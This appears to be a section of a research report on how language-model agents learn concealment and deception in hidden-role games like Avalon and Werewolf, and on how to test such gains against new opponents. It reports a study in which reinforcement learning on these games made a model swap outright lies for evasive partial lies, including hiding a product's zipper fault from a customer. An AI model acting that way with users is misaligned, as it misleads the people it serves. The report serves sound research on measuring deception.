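Ellawela's April 2026 study is closer to what people usually mean by repeated play. The same agents, running on GPT-5.1, play one game after another without any change to the model's weights. After each game, they learn everyone's role, and each writes a short self-assessment and a note on every other player. In later games, each agent receives its last three self-assessments and its accumulated notes on the other players.

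| Games | Players | Memory | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | Yes | Low |
| 60 | 5 to 10 | Yes | Low |
| 60 | 5 to 10 | No | Low |
| 18 | 5 | Yes | 6 games each at low, medium and high |

The agents, who share names with the players in this report's running example, did form reputations. In their notes from the 50-game series, they called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was Good and never after games in which he was Evil. They called Alice "straightforward" 28 times after games in which she was Good and once after a game in which she was Evil. But the agents wrote these notes after learning the roles, so the notes don't show that anyone could tell Good players from Evil ones during play.

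Reputation also affected who went on quests. Ellawela counted favourable words in the notes from the first 20 games, then looked at the approved teams in the remaining 30. The two players with the best reputations got 46% more places on those teams than the two with the worst. Excluding places that leaders gave themselves, the difference was 38%. All five agents ran on the same model, so their reputations probably depended largely on the roles they happened to draw.

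A good reputation would be useful cover for an Evil player, but Ellawela does not separate the team places players got as Evil from those they got as Good. The agents also became wary of relying on past games. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player was Evil this time.

The result most relevant to concealment is Ellawela's count of the games in which Evil players let early quests succeed to build trust, then sabotaged later ones.

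| Reasoning effort | Average thinking time per decision | Games with early quests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.5 seconds | 0 of 6 |
| Medium | 37.5 seconds | 5 of 6 |
| High | 107 seconds | 4 of 6 |
| Low, larger comparison group | – | 27 of 76 |

Medium and high effort together give 9 games out of 12, or 75%, compared with 36% in the larger group of 76 games. Ellawela describes that group as the five-player games in the other three datasets, but those datasets contain only 70 such games, so the group probably includes the six low-effort games in the first row.

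If the games were independent, a split of 0 in 6 against 9 in 12 would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But the agents remembered earlier games in their series. Once an Evil player had won by waiting, all the agents could record this in their notes, and the next Evil players could copy it. Six games at one level of effort may therefore provide much less evidence than six independent games.

More importantly, the comparison varies reasoning effort, not repetition. Effort is a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers, and a model can use the high setting in its first game. To isolate repetition, one would compare early and late games in the 50-game series, or games with and without memory at the same effort. Ellawela doesn't report early passes for either comparison.

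Evil won less often when players remembered past games. Across all group sizes, it won 40 of the 60 games with memory and 48 of the 60 without. The difference of 13 percentage points has a standard error of about 8, so it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, remembering past games helped Good players detect Evil more than it helped Evil players hide.

Merlin's record also varies with effort. In the 60 games with memory at low effort, the published percentages imply that the Assassin guessed correctly in 5 of 25 attempts, compared with about 6 expected from blind guessing. In the smaller dataset, the Assassin was right 67% of the time at low effort, 75% at medium and 100% at high, with only three or four attempts at each level. Longer thinking may help the Assassin more than it helps Merlin to hide, but about ten guesses are too few to tell.

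Delayed sabotage measures how often Evil players hold back an early Fail, which on small quests may just be competent play. In the optimal solution for five players without Merlin, Evil always plays Success on two-person quests. Ellawela's higher-effort agents may have worked out that an early Fail hurts Evil more than it helps.

### The missing comparison

A study that could show whether training increases concealment would have to meet four conditions:

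1. The same agent plays before and after training, from the same deals and in the same seats. The training includes no separate reward for secrecy, such as a penalty for disclosure, since that would be an alternative cause.
2. The researcher compares each role with itself. Merlin might become more guarded while the Minion becomes bolder, and an average would hide both changes.
3. Observers who had no part in the training read each game up to fixed points and give a probability for every hidden role. Some should be people, and the models among them should come from other families.
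4. Both versions play opponents against whom they win about equally often. Otherwise the trained agent may look more secretive only because it has stopped making basic mistakes.

The last condition applies to the agent's overall win rate. Selecting individual games with the same result would distort the comparison, because hiding well is one way to win.

No study of Avalon has made this comparison. The closest study, by He and colleagues, tested four versions of Qwen3-4B on the same 720 deals: untrained, after imitating winning players, and after 180 and 240 updates of reinforcement learning. Its six games include The Resistance but not Avalon.

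| Behaviour (%) | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden side accuses a player it knows to be innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| Hidden side states a known falsehood | 20 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Hidden side tells a white lie | 7 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Resistance spies play Fail | 82 | 64 | 98 | 60 |

The first three rows give shares of the hidden side's speeches. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed the kind of deception more than the amount. The model made fewer claims that other players could check against the record and more accusations that nobody could disprove. The row for known falsehoods leaves out Undercover, a game in which the hidden players often pretend to have the majority's secret word. After 180 updates, half of the hidden side's speeches in that game copied the other side's description.

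Hidden players also copied their opponents, perhaps to blend in. Near copies of an opponent's speech rose from 2% of their speeches after imitation training to 45% after 120 updates, then fell to 3% after 240. In one game of Chameleon, where the hidden player doesn't know a secret word that the others share, the trained model repeated an opponent's clue and then an opponent's accusation. All five players voted against an innocent player. But the copying made the speech less natural. When a language model judged the players on both sides, their average believability rating fell from 6.5 to 5.5 out of 10 over the first 120 updates.

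Meanwhile, the spies became quicker to sabotage quests, and by 180 updates they almost never let one succeed. He et al. kept The Resistance out of training, so the model can't have learned this from winning or losing that game.

Three of the games have informed players on the majority side, whose position is a little like Merlin's:

- In Spyfall, everyone but the Spy knows a secret location and must show this without giving it away. The trained players named the location less often, in 8% of speeches after 180 updates and 3% after 240, compared with 14% after imitation.
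- In Chameleon, the trained players gave away more. The share of clues that were the secret word itself rose from 5% to 20%, and it also rose in all ten runs of the lighter version of the training.
- In Werewolves, the Seer secretly learns other players' roles. Trained Seers announced what they had found in 63% of speeches, up from 35%.

Announcing the truth can be the right choice for a Seer, who doesn't face a final guess that could reverse the result. The three cases show that training on wins can push informed players towards or away from secrecy, depending on the game and perhaps on the opponents.

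The labels from He and colleagues describe what players tried to do, and they come from a model that was given the roles. They don't measure how far an outsider's beliefs moved. The hidden side's win rate against the training opponent also rose from 52% to 74%, so those games don't meet the condition of equal win rates. The hidden side won 37.5% of its games against Qwen3.8-27B, a model not used in training, both before reinforcement learning and after 180 updates. Independent observers could read the games against Qwen3.8-27B and provide most of the missing measurements of belief, at least for the hidden side.

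Zhang and colleagues used blinded human ratings before and after training. Participants rated complete games of nine-player Werewolf from 1 to 5, and the average rating for overall value rose from 1.43 to 2.52. But the trained model played only the Good side, and the raters could see everyone's roles and the Good players' private notes. They judged how well the players reasoned and cooperated, so their ratings don't measure how well anyone hid.

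*AVCORP* lists earlier collections of Avalon games in which people have annotated players' strategies or labelled individual statements as deceptive. A researcher could use these annotations to check an automatic coder before applying it to an agent's games from before and after training.

### Does it carry over outside the game?

No study of Avalon has tested whether concealment learned in the game appears in other settings. This matters mainly for models whose weights have changed, since Strategist's written guides affect a model only when they are in its prompt.

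He and colleagues tested this with the model they had trained, using AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. In one, a customer asks about a product with a known zipper fault. Another model plays the customer, and judges sort the assistant's behaviour in each of 290 conversations into three groups. One group is partial lies, in which the assistant conceals the problem or is evasive about it.

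| Version | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning on the games cut outright falsehoods by about 16 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 22). Partial lies rose by a similar amount, and the share of truthful conversations didn't change significantly. The model had made a similar shift within the games, from claims that others could refute to vaguer statements. For a user who wants to know about the zipper, an evasive answer may be no better than a false one, and it is harder to detect.

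This is the best available evidence that a style of concealment can spread from hidden-role games to ordinary conversations, but it rests on one small model and automated judges. It also lacks a control, because He and colleagues did not give a second copy the same amount of reinforcement learning on games without hidden roles. The shift may therefore not have come from the games' rewards for deception. Compared with the untrained model, the assistant was somewhat more truthful after the whole process, mainly because of the imitation stage.

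Ying and colleagues tested a narrower kind of transfer. Their bidding agents revised a written strategy in one scenario and then used it in nine others. When the revision prompt encouraged deception, agents running on Gemini and Qwen won all nine. When it encouraged honesty, Qwen won 67%. They conclude that deception transfers better than honesty. But the new tasks were all bids for contracts, each scenario accounts for 11 percentage points, and the win rate doesn't measure how well the agents hid anything. In the original setting, Gemini won every bid with a strategy revised for honesty.

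*Four Bridges* (2026) examines transfer in the opposite direction. In the game it introduces, models deceived others 73% of the time on average without being told to, with rates for individual models ranging from 6% to 100%. Two methods for making models more honest, both developed on tasks in which a model reports on itself, also reduced deception in this game. The paper predicts, but does not test, that a model's behaviour in the game is relevant to real deployments, where an agent may also have a goal and private information.

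## Testing whether a gain holds against other opponents

An agent's win rate depends partly on the other players. If the win rate rises after training, the agent may have become better at Avalon, or it may have learned to exploit a weakness in the opponents it practised against.

### How a fixed opponent inflates a gain

Suppose Evil players have two strategies. With early sabotage, they play Fail at the first opportunity. With delayed sabotage, they play Success on the first quests to earn trust and Fail on later ones. Good players use one of two detectors. Detector one relies mainly on who was on failed quests, so it works well against early sabotage. Detector two flags players who behave well on small quests and then push to join larger ones, so it works well against delayed sabotage. The table gives invented win rates for Evil.

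| Evil's strategy | Against detector one | Against detector two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sabotage | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Delayed sabotage | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Each half the time | 55% | 55% | 55% |

An Evil agent that starts with early sabotage and practises only against detector one will learn to delay sabotage. Its win rate against detector one rises from 30% to 80%, but its win rate against detector two falls from 70% to 40%. If Good players can use either detector, the lowest win rate they can hold the agent to rises by only 10 percentage points, from 30% to 40%.

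Evil can do better by choosing a strategy at random before each game. If it picks early sabotage with probability p, it wins (80 − 50p)% of games against detector one and (40 + 30p)% against detector two. The two rates are equal at p = 1/2, where Evil wins 55% of games whichever detector Good uses. An agent that trains only against detector one will not settle on this mixture, because always delaying sabotage wins 80% of games against that detector and the mixture wins only 55%.

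Reinforcement learning made the hidden players that He and colleagues trained win more often against the model they practised against, but not against a model they had never played.

### Rule-based bots and lopsided sides

The simplest fixed opponents are bots that follow written rules. For *AvalonBench* in 2023, Light and colleagues wrote one for each role.

| Bot | Proposals and votes | Quests and the final guess |
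|---|---|---|
| Servant | Rules out role combinations that the quest results contradict, then backs the teams most likely to have no Evil players | Always plays Success |
| Merlin | Backs only teams without Evil players | Always plays Success |
| Minion | Proposes itself and random others, and votes for any team with an Evil player | Plays Fail unless the Assassin is on the same quest |
| Assassin | The same as the Minion | Always plays Fail, then names a random Good player |

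The bots ignore conversation and past votes. On every proposal, the two Evil bots vote alike and Merlin votes the opposite way. An agent trained against them could learn to infer roles from a few votes, but that skill would be nearly useless against Evil players who sometimes vote as a Servant would.

Light and colleagues replaced the Assassin bot with GPT-3.5 and also ran games in which GPT-3.5 played every role.

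| Who plays | Games | Evil wins on quests | Evil wins by naming Merlin | Evil overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots only | 1,000 | 42.7% | 19.1% | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5 as Assassin, no discussion | 30 | 20.0% | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 as Assassin, with discussion | 30 | 0.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 in every seat, with discussion | 60 | 48.3% | 35.0% | 83.3% |

GPT-3.5's success as Assassin in games with discussion probably depended on a Merlin who talked carelessly. Its overall win rate in those 30 games was similar to the bot's, but Evil never won on quests, and won two-thirds of the games because GPT-3.5 correctly named Merlin. The bots could not talk, so a language model that knew their roles wrote their speeches, and Light and colleagues suspect that these speeches gave the roles away. In the games without discussion, GPT-3.5 named Merlin correctly in only about 2 of 24 attempts, when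 blind guessing would have been right in 8.

An agent can judge the other players' sides more accurately and still lose more often. GPT-3.5 also took the place of one Servant bot. With discussion, it judged sides correctly 76% of the time, compared with 72% for the bot, but Good won 22% of its games, compared with 38% with the bot.

Researchers have to report results for Good and Evil separately, because an agent's overall win rate depends partly on how often it plays each side. When GPT-3.5 played every seat, Evil won 83.3% of the games and Good won 16.7%. At those rates, an agent that was Evil in 40% of its five-player games, the expected share, would win 43.3% overall. An equally skilled agent that happened to be Evil in half its games would win 50%, nearly 7 points more.

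### Cycles in self-play

Self-play avoids a fixed opponent, but improving against the latest opponent doesn't always make an agent play better overall. In the example with two detectors, suppose each side repeatedly switches to the strategy that does best against the other side's current one.

| Change | Evil's win rate before | Evil's win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Evil switches to delayed sabotage | 30% | 80% |
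| Good switches to detector two | 80% | 40% |
| Evil switches back to early sabotage | 40% | 70% |
| Good switches back to detector one | 70% | 30% |

Each side has made two changes that improved its results, and both have returned to their original strategies. A researcher who tested each new version only against its current opponent would record four improvements. To detect the cycle, the researcher would have to save old versions and play the newest one against all of them.

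Strategist's population of ten strategies makes such cycles less likely, but it ranks strategies by their average result, which can hide a weakness. If half the opponents use each detector, delayed sabotage wins 60% of games on average, early sabotage 50%, and the even mixture of the two 55%. Strategist would rank delayed sabotage first, although an opponent who switched to detector two could reduce its win rate to 40%.

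### Private conventions

Players who learn together can also come to rely on habits that outsiders don't share. The Minion bot in *AvalonBench* has such a habit built in. It plays Success when the Assassin is on the same quest, on the assumption that the Assassin will play Fail. This works with the Assassin bot, which always plays Fail. If GPT-3.5 is the Assassin and plays Success, the quest passes with two Evil players on it. This may help explain why GPT-3.5 and the Minion bot never won on quests in the games with discussion.

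Training a whole side together makes private conventions more likely. When one model fills every Good seat and the Evil players never learn, the model could develop a code. For example, Merlin might mention the quest number only when a team has no Evil players, and the Servants might learn to approve those teams. Because the Good players share weights, they can all learn the same code during training, which players in a normal game have no chance to arrange. Their win rate would rise, but much of the gain would disappear with unfamiliar partners or against an Assassin who had time to learn the code.

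*Cross-play* tests for this by mixing players from separate training runs. The runs use the same method and differ only in chance events, such as the random deals, so any code the players develop is likely to differ between runs. The win rates below are invented.

| | Servants from run A | Servants from run B |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin from run A | 72% | 48% |
| Merlin from run B | 46% | 70% |

Teams from a single run win 71% of games on average, and teams that mix players from different runs win 47%. The 24-point difference comes from players' familiarity with their own partners. If an untrained team wins 40% against the same opponents, only 7 of the 31 points gained in training carry over to new partners.

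### Strategist against other kinds of feedback

Light and colleagues compared three sources of feedback for Strategist's improvement loop: a language model that criticises each strategy, games against one fixed opponent, and games among the strategies in the population.

| Feedback | GOPS, points ahead of opponents | Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model critic | −0.27 ± 1.1 | 0.37 ± 0.063 |
| One fixed opponent | 0.089 ± 0.86 | 0.62 ± 0.13 |
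| Population | 0.87 ± 1.5 | 0.88 ± 0.06 |

In GOPS, the bidding card game, Light and colleagues collected 24 value heuristics from each method and played them against one another. This is a reasonable test because heuristics improved against a fixed opponent had to face others they had not practised against. Heuristics improved with population feedback scored 0.78 points higher than those improved against a fixed opponent. If the figures are medians with half the interquartile range, as in the comparison of revision methods, that lead is only about 1.2 standard errors. It is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

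The Avalon figures are harder to interpret. One version of the paper labels them as win rates, though 88% would be a remarkably high win rate. Another version labels them "performance" and describes the test as an evaluation of nine generated guides, with feedback from four rounds of discussion. The text also refers to dialogue generation. The figures are therefore almost certainly listeners' ratings of Merlin's speech, on a scale from −2 to 2.

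All three figures also appear among the Merlin scores in the comparison of revision methods. The match for population feedback is expected, since both experiments test Strategist with that method. But the score for the fixed opponent also equals the one for greedy search, and the score for the critic equals the one for best-first search with thought. The ranges match as well. Light and colleagues may have copied figures from one table to the other by mistake. The matches could also be a coincidence, because ratings averaged over so few speeches can take only a few values.

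At best, the experiment suggests that population feedback helps the loop write guides that GPT-3.5 listeners rate more highly. It gives no evidence that population feedback leads to more wins in Avalon than feedback from a fixed opponent.

### Strategist against other agents

Light and colleagues also played Strategist against ReAct and ReCon, two agents that choose moves by prompting a language model.

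| Opponent | Opponent's win rate | Strategist's win rate | Tokens per round, opponent and Strategist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 47.5% ± 2.5 | 52.5% ± 2.5 | 56 and 164 |
| ReCon | 38.9% ± 5.5 | 61.1% ± 5.5 | 246 and 248 |

If the ± figures are standard errors, Strategist scored one standard error above even against ReAct and two above even against ReCon. The narrow lead over ReAct could therefore be luck, and Strategist generated about three times as much text as ReAct. The lead over ReCon is more convincing. Light and colleagues don't report either result separately for each side, although one side may have won far more often than the other.

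The agents' ranking also differs between tests. ReAct lost to Strategist by less than ReCon did, but ReCon won slightly more often than ReAct in the pool of agents later used to test the Refiner, the speech-rewriting model. Strategist won more often than both in that pool, using a different language model. This gives some independent support for its advantage.

### Unfamiliar language models

Zhang and colleagues had their trained model play all the Good seats in nine-player Werewolf against nine language models that it had not faced in training, with 100 games against each.

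| Model playing the werewolves | Good's win rate | Share of werewolves voted out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 94% | 84.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 91% | 78.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 90% | 80.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 90% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 87% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 81% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72% | 62.1% |

Zhang and colleagues don't give the untrained model's win rates against these opponents. In training, however, the Good team's win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to between 95% and 100%. Given that starting point, even 72% is very likely a large gain. The team's lower result against Kimi-K2.5 could mean that some of its skill was specific to the training opponent, or that Kimi-K2.5 is a stronger werewolf. Testing the untrained model against the same nine opponents would help distinguish these explanations.

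Seven of the nine opponents come from the Qwen family, so the test is less varied than it looks. None of them had trained to beat this team. The result also covers only Good players in Werewolf, where no Assassin can reverse a Good win by identifying an informed player. This is good evidence that skill at finding werewolves can carry over to new opponents, but it does not test whether a Merlin could stay hidden from a new Assassin.

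The opponent can even change which of two teams does better. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) played several Good teams against several Evil teams in six-player Avalon without Merlin. Their own agent, GRAIL, tracks each player's likely side with a probability model and uses a language model to read and write messages. Each figure is Good's win rate over 20 games.

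| Good team | Against random play | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% |

The same GRAIL agent wins anywhere from 45% to 95% of its games depending on its opponent. ReCon does 25 points better than o4-mini when both play against DeepSeek-R1, but 25 points worse when both play against o4-mini. That reversal is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real. A researcher who tested against only one of these opponents could rank either team first.

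Teammates can have an equally large effect. Replacing one ReCon agent with a GRAIL agent in a team of four left Good's win rate against o4-mini at 25%, while a team of four GRAIL agents won 90% of its games. Testing an agent in only one seat can therefore miss a gain that appears when it fills the whole team.

### Games against people

Rahimirad and colleagues also tested GRAIL against people. In each group of three participants, two played Evil and one played Good alongside three agents. Each group played one game with GRAIL agents and one with agents running on o4-mini, in random order. The researchers did not tell participants that some players were programs.

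The Good side won 10 of its 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with the other agents (27%). Rahimirad and colleagues report a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference of 40 percentage points has a standard error of about 17, so the true advantage could be large or quite small. GRAIL was significantly better than the human players at approving teams without Evil players and rejecting teams that included them.

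The participants didn't know about the agents, which is an advantage over Strategist's human study, where everyone knew that all the other players were programs. People may play differently against a program, perhaps by looking for habits that a person wouldn't have. However, Rahimirad and colleagues write that GRAIL agents on the same team repeated themselves, which made them easy for people to detect. Some participants may therefore have guessed that they were playing with programs.

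The agents were less sure of players' roles in games with people than in games with other agents. Rahimirad and colleagues concluded that people deceive better than language models do. Kao and colleagues concluded the opposite from Mafia, so which of the two deceives better may depend on the game and on who is trying to detect the deception.

GRAIL did not learn by self-play. Its probability model was trained on records of more than 100,000 games, mostly or entirely between people. That training may have helped it here. The study is therefore useful mainly as a design for testing agents that do learn by self-play. To test concealment, a researcher would add Merlin and the Assassin, give an agent Merlin's role and have a person make the final guess.

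### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Unfamiliar opponents may not reveal an agent's worst weakness. In the example with two detectors, a test against several new Good teams would miss the weakness of delayed sabotage if they all used detector one. A *best response*, the policy that does best against one given, unchanging policy, would find it. *Exploitability* measures how much that opponent costs the agent:

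exploitability = result under optimal play − result against a best response

In the example, Evil can guarantee a 55% win rate by mixing early and delayed sabotage evenly. Good can hold Evil to 55% by using detector one in 3/8 of games and detector two in the rest. Exploitability is therefore 55 − 30 = 25 points for early sabotage, 15 for delayed sabotage, and zero for the even mixture. Practice against detector one raised the agent's measured win rate by 50 points and lowered its exploitability by 10 points.

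Calculating a best response exactly means working through the whole game, which takes far too long in large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) train an approximate one instead. This is an ordinary learning problem because the opponent's policy is fixed. Their program uses information-set MCTS, guided by a neural network that learns which positions are good against that opponent. It samples the opponent's hidden cards using the exact probabilities implied by the opponent's policy and moves so far.

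One of their experiments shows that direct matches can understate how exploitable an agent is. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning in Leduc poker, a very small form of poker, and played it against a strong program that had learned by regret minimisation. The agent lost 0.72 per game on average to this program, which played well in general but did not look for the agent's particular mistakes. A best response to the agent would have won about 2.4 per game, making the agent slightly more exploitable than a player who chose moves at random.

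That agent had little training, and *Student of Games* (2021) reports a much better result for the same learning method. In Leduc poker, that method's best version reached an exploitability of 78 thousandths of a big blind (the standard unit bet) per hand. The lowest exploitability for information-set MCTS across many settings was 465 thousandths. Strategist's planner belongs to the same family as information-set MCTS, so its search alone does not guarantee good play against a well-prepared opponent.

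An opponent trained to beat an agent gives only a lower bound on how much that agent can lose. In a larger poker game, opponents trained with Timbers and colleagues' method won 99% of what a best response could win from a random player, but only 69% against a player who always called. If such an opponent fails to beat an Avalon agent, the agent may be robust or the opponent may need more training.

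Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since a best response beats both every time. They also suggest measuring how much training an exploiting opponent needs before it starts to win.

### Strong players that lose to weak ones

Go provides a clear example of a strong agent with a hidden weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, a program that learned mainly by self-play and plays better than any person. These opponents did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by causing it to make serious blunders.

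The attack on KataGo also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to use it. Wang and colleagues also found that the weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained against such attacks. After a developer tries to fix a weakness, a fair test therefore needs a newly trained opponent, because the old one may no longer be able to exploit what remains.

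Avalon has hidden information and conversation, which Go lacks, and these create many more ways to mislead an agent. For example, an adversary might discover that an agent playing a Servant trusts anyone who agrees with it twice. Ordinary opponents would rarely do this, so games against them would not reveal the weakness.

### How to train such an opponent for Avalon

Researchers who have trained a Good team in Avalon can reuse most of their setup to test whether its gain holds against other opponents. They can freeze the team, put a learning model in the Evil seats and run the same training program again. The Assassin is a promising role to train first, because it was the only one that improved steadily when Zhang and colleagues rewarded only wins.

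Suppose a trained Merlin's team completes three quests in 90% of five-player games. Against an Assassin who guesses blindly among the three Good players, the team wins 0.9 × 2/3 = 60% of games. If an Assassin trained against this team learns to name Merlin 60% of the time, the team's win rate falls to 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, a 24-point drop from a weakness that blind guessing didn't expose. The trained Assassin's success rate would measure how much Merlin's habits reveal.

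Timbers and colleagues' search would be harder to apply to agents that talk. Updating its beliefs exactly would require the probability of each statement the frozen agent made, for every role that agent might have. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require these probabilities, since the new opponent only has to play games and observe the results.

The calculation is easier for agents that don't speak. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains that if an opponent's policy is fixed in a two-player game, a program can find a best response within its search tree in one pass, working backwards from the end, without the repeated rounds of CFR. The rule-based bots from *AvalonBench* would be suitable targets because their probabilities are known and they ignore conversation.

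### Exploitability with more than two players

Exploitability is defined relative to the result each player can guarantee with optimal play. In a two-player zero-sum game, that result is a single number, the value of the game. With more players, an equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing comparable, because two opponents can change their strategies together or a partner can play badly.

If every other player in Avalon tried to make a Servant lose, the Servant would have no chance, because the other Good players could vote for bad teams and reject good ones. Researchers would learn nothing useful about the Servant from such a test, so they have to decide which seats the agent controls, which the adversary controls, and how everyone else plays.

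Treating each side as a single player solves part of this problem. The researcher freezes all the Good players and trains all the Evil players together. If the Good team in a five-player game wins 50% against the trained Evil team, it falls 16.7 points short of the computed limit of 66.7%, although having to talk in public may explain part of the shortfall. The trained Evil team may also be weaker than a true best response, in which case the Good team's worst-case win rate is below 50%.

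The reverse test, training a Good team against frozen Evil players, is much less informative. The team can invent a code that the Evil players don't know and use it to find out who is Good, so even excellent Evil players would look highly exploitable. A better way to test an Evil agent is to train a single Good player alongside unfamiliar teammates, who don't know the code either.

### A test procedure

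A test of a trained Avalon agent could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Balance the roles.** Play the agent from before and after training in every role equally often, against the same opponents. Report Good and Evil separately, and report Merlin and the Assassin separately from their teammates.
2. **Use held-out models.** Choose opponents from several model families that had no part in training or in selecting the final version. Report the worst result as well as the average. COS-PLAY, for example, faced only GPT-5.4 in its Avalon tests.
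3. **Mix training runs.** Train the agent at least three times and combine players from different runs. A large drop from same-run to mixed teams suggests private conventions.
4. **Train a new adversary.** Freeze the agent, train opponents to beat it, and record both their win rate and how many games they needed. Repeat this for the untrained agent, and again after any repair.
5. **Play against people.** Have the same people face both versions in random order, without knowing which is which.

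Comparing these results helps explain a gain. If the agent improves only against its training opponents, it has probably learned their habits. If it improves against held-out opponents but only with partners from its own run, it has more likely learned a convention it shares with those partners. If it passes both tests but loses badly to the new adversary, it has improved against ordinary opponents, but an opponent who studies it can still exploit it.

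### How many games a test needs

The number of games depends on the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. For two agents with win rates near p that differ by d, the usual approximation is:

games per agent = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Near a win rate of 50%, detecting a 5-point difference requires 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 games per agent.

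| Difference to detect | Games per agent |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 20 points | 100 |
| 40 points | 25 |

By this standard, the 100 games that Zhang and colleagues played against each model are enough to detect differences of about 20 points. GRAIL's tests used 20 games per pairing against agents, enough to detect about 44 points, and 15 games per agent with people, enough to detect about 51. The formula applies to each comparison, so detecting a 5-point gain separately for Good and for Evil takes about 1,570 games per agent on each side.

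These numbers refer to games, not seats, because teammates win and lose together. Each game also provides less independent evidence when agents remember earlier games.

A comparison of training methods needs several training runs of each, even if the agent from each run then plays fewer games. Extra games measure one trained agent more precisely, but another run of the same method may turn out quite differently, as happened when He and colleagues repeated their single-seat training.

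Games with people are the hardest to run in these numbers. Strategist's games with discussion took 30 to 40 minutes each. At that length, 1,570 games would take about 800 to 1,050 hours for each agent, so a human study of realistic size can detect only large gains. Researchers could first use tests without human players to find situations where an agent is likely to fail, then check those situations in the human games.
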